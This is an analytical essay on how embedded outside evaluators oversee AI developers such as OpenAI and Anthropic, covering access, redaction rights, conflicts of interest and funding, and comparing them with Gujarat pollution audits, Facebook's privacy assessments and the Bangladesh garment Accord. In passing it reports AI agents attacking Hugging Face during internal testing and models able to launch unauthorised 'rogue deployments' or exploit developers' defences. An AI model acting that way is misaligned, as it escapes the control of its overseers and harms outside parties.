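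Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'", she said, with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

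That answer covers cases where an evaluator knows whom to ask for. It does much less for an engineer with bad news, who would have to tell the company about the conversation before it properly starts. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR, few engineers will want to be the subject of such a notice. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting employees contact assessors in confidence and reviewing only what the assessors want to publish.

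### Redaction and publication

Developers and evaluators agree that developers can remove some information, but disagree about how much and about what an evaluator can tell readers afterwards. OpenAI's terms on this have improved quickly. In June its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's whole post. Under its November agreement with Apollo, OpenAI could ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but could not ask for a removal simply because a finding was unfavourable.

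Transluce's agreement contains a more serious limit. Its team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since rivals would learn from the results what it is about to release. But models in internal testing attacked Hugging Face, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about their successors until OpenAI releases them. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, will at least receive the unredacted findings.

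Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News, these include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, much the same things that METR is not supposed to see. If Anthropic kept strictly to that list, METR would lose little to redaction.

METR's first big report on Anthropic after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much less reassuring. It opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", a far wider right. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR began the assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so it may have worked under older ones.

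The conflict was unusually sharp because METR was estimating how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and a good explanation of how a company doubled its speed would help its rivals do the same. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research.

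Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers that remain. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check how METR settled on 2, because much of what persuaded it is missing.

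### The right to describe one's own limits

An evaluator that cannot publish its evidence may still be able to disclose that restriction. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can explain the conditions it works under, how redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. At Anthropic, METR can go further and argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

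The right to disclose redactions makes secrecy a little harder. Without it, a developer can remove a damaging page and readers will assume that the report is complete. When the removal is made public, journalists and attorneys general can ask about it. METR's November report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which parts they are taking on trust.

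The right has limits. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. An evaluator also can't disclose a gap it hasn't noticed. And if every report includes a paragraph about redactions, readers may skip it.

### One awkward finding under two contracts

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run, and nobody has written this down.

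If an Anthropic employee knows that staff switched off monitoring over a weekend, she can tell METR without asking anyone. METR can then look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask her colleagues. If it reports that staff switched off monitoring for about two days, Anthropic cannot veto the sentence. If METR also explains why the monitor slowed the run, and the reason reveals something about the model's architecture, Anthropic can remove the reason but not the finding, and METR can tell readers that it disagrees with the cut. Under the broader redaction right in METR's November report, Anthropic could have removed the finding itself as non-public information, and METR could have said only that it had relied on evidence it couldn't show.

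At OpenAI, the outcome depends first on whether she is on Apollo's approved list. If she isn't, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before she gets far into the story, and she may well decide to keep it to herself. If she is, Apollo hears about the weekend but can't publish it on her word alone. Before Apollo can publish, either OpenAI must formally attest that her statement is true or Apollo must establish the fact independently.

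Apollo has access to monitoring systems and to the behaviour they flagged, which may be enough. But if the records show nothing flagged over a weekend, the monitor could have been off or the models could have behaved well. If Apollo can't tell which, it has to ask for the attestation. If OpenAI provides it, the public gets the finding with the company's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

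Readers of that report would learn that Apollo could not establish whether monitoring had been continuous, which leaves open whether the engineer was right. METR's readers would know that the monitor was off.

Requiring a company to attest to a claim helps keep gossip out of an evaluator's report. One engineer's memory is weak evidence, and an evaluator that published gossip would soon lose the trust of both the company and the public. Attestation also puts the company on record, which could matter if an attorney general later finds that the claim was false. But an evaluator can also guard against gossip by asking a second engineer. OpenAI's rule instead makes the evaluator ask the company, which has the most to lose if the claim is true.

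### Settling disputes

Evaluators and companies will disagree over redactions, and the contracts let the company decide most of these disputes. Transluce has the clearest published procedure. Its team takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly. This is close to the unfiltered communication with boards that signatories of the evaluators' letter requested.

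The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so it is somewhat independent of management but not of OpenAI. Its part-time members would have to understand a technical dispute and overrule the executives before the six-week pilot ended. An evaluator might reasonably go directly to the committee only for something serious.

None of the published procedures sends unresolved disputes to an outside arbitrator. METR's remedy at Anthropic is publicity, which works if the press is interested in a redacted paragraph. A developer that believes an evaluator has published a secret can go to court, at least under contracts like the one Reuters saw. Evaluators therefore have good reason to leave out anything that might count as a secret, even if the developer doesn't demand it. The letter asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, which Transluce's published terms neither offer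 nor rule out.

A neutral lawyer or engineer with clearance to read the disputed passage could settle most of these arguments in a day. Only one more person would learn the company's secret, and the evaluator would get a decision from someone outside the argument.

### Conflicts, leaks and cooling-off

Outsiders worry about conflicts of interest from an evaluator's ties to the company it is judging, while the company worries about ties to its competitors. Accenture's business with Anthropic is a conflict of the first kind. Anthropic says in its update that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

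Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looks the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire will embed researchers who study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may be very useful, but a company that OpenAI might still want to buy is badly placed to tell the public that OpenAI's training has gone wrong.

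To prevent leaks, the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Extending the bar to their whole organisations would have seriously harmed oversight, because so few can do this work. METR is now embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, says that the team at Anthropic is separated from METR's other staff and has confidentiality obligations. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also removes one of the main advantages of having the same evaluator at both companies, which is that METR could notice when they have the same problem.

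The published terms of the Transluce pilot don't include a cooling-off period, which would cover the time after an assessment, when an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods might take a job there or at another company. Instead, OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's staff before they are embedded, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company could use them to keep out an evaluator who has criticised it, and the evaluator's employer might find it easier to send someone else than to argue.

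### Length and team size

The evaluation teams are small, with six people from METR working inside Anthropic and six from Apollo going to OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them, but he still preferred six evaluators to none.

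METR's report on Anthropic gives some idea of what a small team can do. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked for just over 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews to answer essentially one question. Their answer was a range from 1.3 to 3. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, they will have roughly 100 person-weeks, or 25 for each of their four claims. That is probably enough to find a serious problem if one is easy to find, but too little to be confident that there isn't one.

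Transluce has six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. The short period lets OpenAI try out the arrangement without committing itself. It also benefits Transluce, though less, because Transluce can withdraw without having rebuilt its whole organisation around the contract. The two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

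Fixed periods also let a company know when the evaluators will arrive and leave, so it can start a risky training run the week after they go. More staff would not solve this problem. GovAI proposed continuous assessment partly to suit risks that keep changing. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet GovAI's standard of a report every quarter, but only until the pilot ends.

### How the agreements compare with the September pledges

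Anthropic has kept most of Amodei's promise. METR has desks, laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's risk assessment teams, and it can talk to employees. Two doubts remain. The pledge covered training pipelines as well as finished models, and METR can't see the architecture. Amodei also promised publication without editorial control. Anthropic doesn't control METR's conclusions, but it has a lot of control over which facts are published, and its redactions in November show how little of the evidence may remain. METR's next report should show whether the narrower categories have made a difference.

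OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Korbak, the researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the September post "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

Mother Jones went further, arguing that an assessment isn't independent if the company decides much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objection to different terms has some force, because a company that negotiates separately with four small organisations can offer each one the least it will accept. Steinhardt had signed a letter demanding the same access as highly privileged employees, and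 eight weeks later his organisation, Transluce, settled for much less. He may still have been right to settle, because Transluce now knows more about OpenAI's tests than it would if it had refused.

OpenAI defended the terms in a statement to NPR, saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila added that the company would share what it learned to help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The company has a point, since no law or industry agreement sets a standard. But the evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted more of them.

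In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to come. OpenAI also cites the White House accord, which is much easier to meet than the standard in Altman's post. The accord requires an independent assessment of safety controls and doesn't mention an employee's access.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have worked with evaluators on older terms. Google DeepMind and Meta, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in METR's risk report of early 2026. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

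This access was valuable, although only Anthropic let METR place someone inside, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR's report concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without their developers' permission. The evaluator at Anthropic also found specific weaknesses in the company's defences that a model could exploit.

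xAI did not take part in that report, but it has provided METR with model access and free use for other work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The evaluators' letter links to posts by Musk and by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the calls from company leaders for embedded evaluation. Google, Meta and xAI also promised in the White House accord to use an independent external auditor, and the administration's deadline for hiring one is 31 December 2026. They could meet that deadline without giving the auditor a desk, a laptop or the right to publish anything.

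## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Google, Meta and xAI will each choose and pay the auditor that the White House accord requires. Most industries work this way. Listed companies hire their own accountants, and food producers hire the firms that certify their factories. The auditor then depends for its income on the company it is judging.

### How a report softens without anyone asking

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for a year and can hire a different one the next. The evaluator finds a fault that a fair-minded person could call serious or minor. Nobody at the developer mentions the contract, but the evaluator knows that the people who decide whether to renew it will read the report, and it calls the fault minor.

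A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can drop a blunt one without explaining why. Other evaluators notice. Even if none of them changes its habits, reports get gentler on average, because firms known for leniency win more work and blunt firms shrink. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this also affects prices. If the auditor and the client both know roughly what the report will conclude, careful measurement is wasted money, and an auditor who skips it can charge less than one who doesn't.

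A small inequality, again a simplification, shows where reformers can intervene. An evaluator gains by shading a report when

b > x × d

Suppose an honest report would lose an evaluator $1 million in future business. If shading the report in the developer's favour has a 2 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million, for example through the loss of its licence or good name, then shading protects $1 million at an expected cost of $200,000. Many evaluators would still report honestly, but they would be $800,000 worse off on average.

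### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were good. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

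The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 of them to a new scheme for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme changed four things:

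1. **Choice.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Pay.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year only, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

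Near the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old scheme for comparison. Auditors had recorded about 85 percent of readings at these plants as within the legal limits, but the engineers found only 56 percent were, so about 29 readings in every 100 were false passes. Auditors recorded many of these as just inside the limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, they reported 73 percent of plants in the narrow band below the limit. The engineers found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit.

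The new scheme cut false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 in 100 readings. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they didn't depend on the owner.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the average plant in the new scheme had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the average plant in the old one. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old scheme, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants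 far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

Nobody can say which of the changes did the work. The researchers introduced them as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts need each other:

- Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.
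- A higher fee fails if nobody checks, since a plant can still bribe the auditor.
- Re-checks are weaker if plants can still shop around, because leniency continues to bring in work.

Two comparisons outside the randomised design give limited evidence about individual parts of the new scheme. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors at plants under the old scheme became more accurate after a recent re-check.

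Assigning auditors and paying them from a pool removed most of b in the inequality, while re-checks raised x. The old scheme already had a large d because auditors could lose their certificates, but that threat didn't matter with x close to zero.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors. One important difference with AI is that two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would try to escape its controls, whereas two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. This makes it harder to detect when an evaluator shades its results, and easier for the evaluator to excuse doing so.

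### What the Facebook assessments missed

In 2011 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy practices and accepted an order that required an outside assessment every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

PwC's 2017 assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough "to provide reasonable assurance", as MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* reports. But Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, illicitly collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. It collected data on as many as 87 million users. Facebook found out in late 2015, during the period PwC assessed.

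This doesn't prove that PwC shaded its report. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) notes that the heavily redacted text doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about the data. An assessor who checks that controls run as described can also pass a company with the wrong controls. Still, an assessor who wants to be rehired has little reason to look for what the client hasn't mentioned.

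Few people could have caught the mistake. PwC (2018) restricted the report to Facebook's management and the FTC. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, but only after the scandal broke. The FTC had been receiving the assessments all along, but according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, it did not charge Facebook with a violation between 2012 and 2018.

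In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the terms for its outside assessor. The assessor now had to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on statements from management. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, but Facebook still paid it. The FTC evidently thought that the power to dismiss the assessor mattered more than who paid it. The Gujarat results give this view some support, though they don't show the separate effect of each.

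### Accenture as customer, partner and evaluator

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026. It will assess Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

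Anthropic and Accenture announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture agreed to train 30,000 consultants on Claude (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The arrangement fails the evaluators' conflict-of-interest condition.

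According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic openly said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Until then, it plans to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements. Urgency explains why Anthropic paid the evaluator itself, since nobody could have set up a pool in the six days between Amodei's essay and the announcement, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner for the job.

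The fee itself is probably a minor worry. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The joint business matters more, because Accenture's consultants will find it harder to sell Claude to a bank if their colleagues have just called it unsafe. Similarly, research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

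Anthropic also depends on Accenture, its largest Claude Code customer, and would hesitate to dismiss it over a harsh report. Accenture can therefore be blunter than a small nonprofit can, but it may not want to be, since both companies make money when Claude sells well. Accenture had also announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, and it plans to evaluate other developers. It therefore benefits from sales across the whole industry, which would reassure a rival developer but might not reassure the public.

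American accounting has faced a similar problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit. (Accenture, once Andersen's consulting arm, had separated from it before the collapse.) A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling its products.

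### Evaluators who don't send a bill

AFP reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic has discussed pilots with METR and other organisations that would cover their own costs.

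AFP reports that critics still question METR's independence, including David Sacks, who points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. As AFP describes it, METR's commitment on funding covers companies and executives, but not investors or ordinary engineers who have made money from Anthropic shares. Some of the people most willing to fund AI safety work made their money this way, and refusing all of them might leave METR short of money. Publishing large donors' holdings in AI companies would be more practical.

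An evaluator can also receive payment in kind, such as METR's desks at Anthropic or the free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. Accepting a desk is reasonable, because an evaluator has to be on site to inspect a company. Free computing is different, because an evaluator could pay for it from a pooled fund if one existed.

Access is worth more to an evaluator than fees. METR's reputation, recruitment and probably its donations depend on seeing things that other outsiders can't, so losing an invitation could hurt it more than losing a fee. METR charged nothing for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 and still let Anthropic edit the summary. An evaluator that charges nothing can therefore still have a large bias, b, toward the developer.

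SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier, is in a more delicate position because it has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic is deciding whether to promote it. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting a new partner on a small job is sensible, but the reviewers don't need a threat or a hint to notice that their review could affect the decision. Anthropic could reduce the problem by writing down the criteria for promotion in advance, such as a record of keeping secrets, and excluding the content of the review from them.

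### Comparing the remedies

Each common remedy changes a different part of the inequality.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or levied funding | Takes the fee out of b | Whoever runs the pool can favour gentle evaluators | Donors fund METR; Anthropic favours a pool in the long term |
| Assignment by a third party | Stops the company from switching to a gentler evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and some have ties to rivals | Illinois leaves the hiring to developers |
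| Accreditation | Raises d, because the evaluator has a licence to lose | Does little if nobody checks the work | California's process for validating auditors |
| Re-checks | Raise x | A second team has to see the same secrets | The evaluators' letter requested several evaluators per developer, a partial substitute |

A levy would be cheap. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue paid 0.1 percent, the pool would receive $20 million a year. At $500,000 per evaluator, including salary and computing, that would fund 40 people, compared with the six from METR now at Anthropic. Deciding who runs the pool would be harder. If developers held most of the seats on its board, they could keep cutting grants to the bluntest evaluators.

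Random assignment suited Gujarat because it had around 40 audit firms able to do much the same job. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI developer, and a developer may have good reason to refuse one of them. For example, Anthropic has held early discussions with Hugging Face, but OpenAI might fairly object if an assigning body sent it Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Arbitration often handles such objections with a strike list. A neutral body could name five qualified evaluators, let the developer strike out two, and pick one of the rest. This would make the neutral body powerful, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has already cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to AFP.

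Re-checks look like the most neglected remedy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, or read a random sample of the same transcripts. The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States could do this, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, since they already handle developers' secrets and don't need the contract. A model's results vary from run to run, so the second team should ask whether it would have reached a materially different conclusion. The developer would have to keep the model and its records long enough for the re-check.

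### What the new laws adopt

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory, an improvement on the voluntary agreements. But under SB 315 the developer commissions the audit, so it can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The scheme that failed in Gujarat had the same arrangement. Publishing a summary helps a little, because a journalist or former employee may recognise something false in it, but a summary rarely contains enough detail for anyone to repeat the audit. Legislators still have until January 2028 to add re-checks, which they could do without changing the rest of the law.

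California's laws of September 2026 rely on a form of accreditation, a process for validating AI auditors. A 2025 bill, AB 1405, had already proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Validation should keep out firms that know nothing about AI, which is useful in a young market where anyone can call themselves an auditor. But it doesn't by itself change who hires or pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, and that didn't keep them honest. The success of California's process will probably depend on whether the state ever withdraws a validation, and on whether anyone is in a position to tell it that it should.

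*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and proposes handing much of the regulator's job to private firms. Governments would set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete on method and price. Governments would not need to match the companies' technical knowledge or rewrite their rules with every new model, which is a serious advantage when models change every few months.

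The proposal keeps both features that caused trouble in Gujarat, since the company chooses and pays its regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have worse results. It is much less promising for catastrophes. If a regulator overlooks a danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year, its record will almost certainly look perfect for a decade.

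California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, had a similar design. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would then want certification voluntarily, much as Baron and Diermeier's reward r makes a firm readier to concede. But the defence also makes leniency more valuable, because a lenient verifier would offer developers legal protection as well as a good report. A bill of this kind therefore needs random assignment or re-checks more than an ordinary audit law does.

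## Binding agreements in garments and farming

Legislators can make a company accept an inspector that it cannot replace. Where they haven't, outsiders can try to get similar terms by contract. Garment unions got them from clothing brands, and Florida farmworkers got them from restaurant chains and supermarkets, although these companies had no legal duty to deal with either group. Both groups used the buyers' purchase orders as leverage to open the factories and farms to inspection.

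### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, where several factories made clothes for foreign brands. It was built for shops and offices, and four of its floors had no planning permission. On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared. The next day the bank and shops on the lower floors were closed, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of the factories shortly before the collapse (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*).

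Primark and Walmart were among the brands whose suppliers worked in Rana Plaza. *After Rana Plaza* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2015) examines how outsiders got brands to sign an enforceable contract, and credits an alliance between unions and campaign groups. Unions could speak for garment workers but had little power in a supply chain where a brand can move its orders elsewhere. Campaign groups could damage a brand's reputation, but the workers had not chosen them as representatives.

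The Clean Clothes Campaign told shoppers which brands had bought from Rana Plaza and urged them to press those brands to sign the agreement. In the United States and Canada, the Workers Rights Consortium got students to ask universities to write it into their licences for university-branded clothing. The global unions IndustriALL and UNI, federations of national unions, used this pressure to hold out for a contract with real obligations.

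Unions and campaign groups had also drafted a memorandum on fire and building safety in March 2012, 13 months before the collapse. It needed four companies to take effect, and only two, PVH and Tchibo, had signed. In early May 2013 the German government sponsored a meeting of retailers and campaign groups that set a deadline of midnight on 16 May, 22 days after the collapse, according to Wikipedia's article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

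### What the brands signed

A steering committee with three company seats and three union seats ran the programme. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, supplied a neutral chair. The committee decided by majority if it could not agree, so the ILO chair could break a tie.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years and bound each brand to four main duties:

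1. Require its suppliers to accept inspections and make repairs by fixed dates, and stop buying from a supplier that still refuses after a warning.
2. Make sure its suppliers can afford the repairs, for example through better prices, loans or direct payments.
3. Keep ordering at roughly the same volume from its main suppliers for two years, as long as that is commercially viable.
4. Pay a share of the programme's costs in proportion to how much it buys, up to $500,000 a year.

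The brands' duty to keep ordering was as important as their duty to stop. A factory owner who expects to lose the order whatever he does has no reason to pay for a fire door. The Accord gave him a way to keep his customers. An AI developer attacked by several critics can't get an equivalent assurance from any one of them.

The committee appointed a Safety Inspector who could not work for a company, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's timetable or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Factory managers, workers' representatives and brands received each report within two weeks of the inspection, and the public received it within six weeks. No signatory had a right to redact the reports, though the public lists did not show which brand bought from which factory.

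Four campaign groups signed as witnesses: the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Workers Rights Consortium, the International Labor Rights Forum and the Maquila Solidarity Network. Only the parties could bring a dispute, so a witness could not take a brand to arbitration.

### The two arbitrations

Under the Accord, a union took a complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes the only two cases the court administered under the original agreement. IndustriALL and UNI filed both cases, one in July 2016 and the other in October 2016, and each case was against a global fashion brand.

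In September 2017 a tribunal of three arbitrators ruled that it could hear the claims. It kept the brands' names secret but had redacted versions of its orders published. Both brands settled before the hearing due in March 2018.

IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) gives the unions' side of the second case. The unions argued that the brand had not made its factories fix hazards on time or ensured that they could afford to. When the unions filed, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished repairs, and each had at least one high-risk hazard, such as missing fire doors. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund the unions run for supply-chain workers.

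That is at most about $13,000 per factory, which would cover little of the cost of a sprinkler system. The claim may have had more effect than the money. One supplier's completed repairs rose from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent in the year after the unions filed, though many other suppliers stayed near 50 percent.

These cases are the best evidence, though mixed, that private organisations can enforce an oversight contract against a large company. The unions got money and some repairs, but it took them 15 to 17 months, and the American law firm Covington & Burling represented them for free. Because both brands settled, no tribunal has ruled on what a brand must do to make repairs affordable. The secrecy also spared the brands a public scandal, which may have made them more willing to pay.

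### The Alliance

Several large North American companies, including Gap and Walmart, did not join the Accord. In 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which was also a five-year program and had its own inspections and training. The companies ran it themselves, and no union had a contract that let it take a member company to arbitration.

Donaghey and Reinecke compare the Alliance and the Accord as examples of different traditions. The Alliance follows corporate social responsibility, in which a company decides what it owes to others. The Accord follows what they call industrial democracy, in which workers' representatives share the decisions and can hold the company to them. They conclude that a company-led scheme can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that lasting oversight needs workers' involvement.

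The short-run result is unsurprising, because engineers can install a fire door equally well for a company or a union. The difference between the two arrangements matters when a company no longer wants to pay. Critics of Donaghey and Reinecke's description also have a point that Bangladeshi garment workers still had very little say in their own factories, regardless of who sat on the committee.

The Alliance also gave brands that disliked the Accord an alternative to cite. Outsiders who offer a strong contract should expect companies to produce a milder one of their own.

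### Safer factories and perhaps fewer jobs

By January 2018 the Accord's inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 hazards. Factories had fixed 83 percent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) gives an average of 81 percent of hazards fixed across 1,759 Bangladeshi factories in August 2026. Comparing the two percentages understates progress, because inspectors kept returning and had recorded almost 294,000 findings by August 2026. But hundreds of factories still have hazards 13 years after the collapse.

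Repair rates show whether factories kept to the agreement. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2019) looks at what happened to workers. It uses Bangladesh's labour force surveys to compare garment workers with other workers before and after Rana Plaza, both in the districts with most of the export factories and elsewhere. A later version of the paper reports that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, that gain would move a worker from the middle of the range to above nearly four-fifths of workers.

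The effect on pay is less clear. The 2019 version found that women's hourly wages had fallen and that fewer workers had written contracts, while the later version found no loss of wages.

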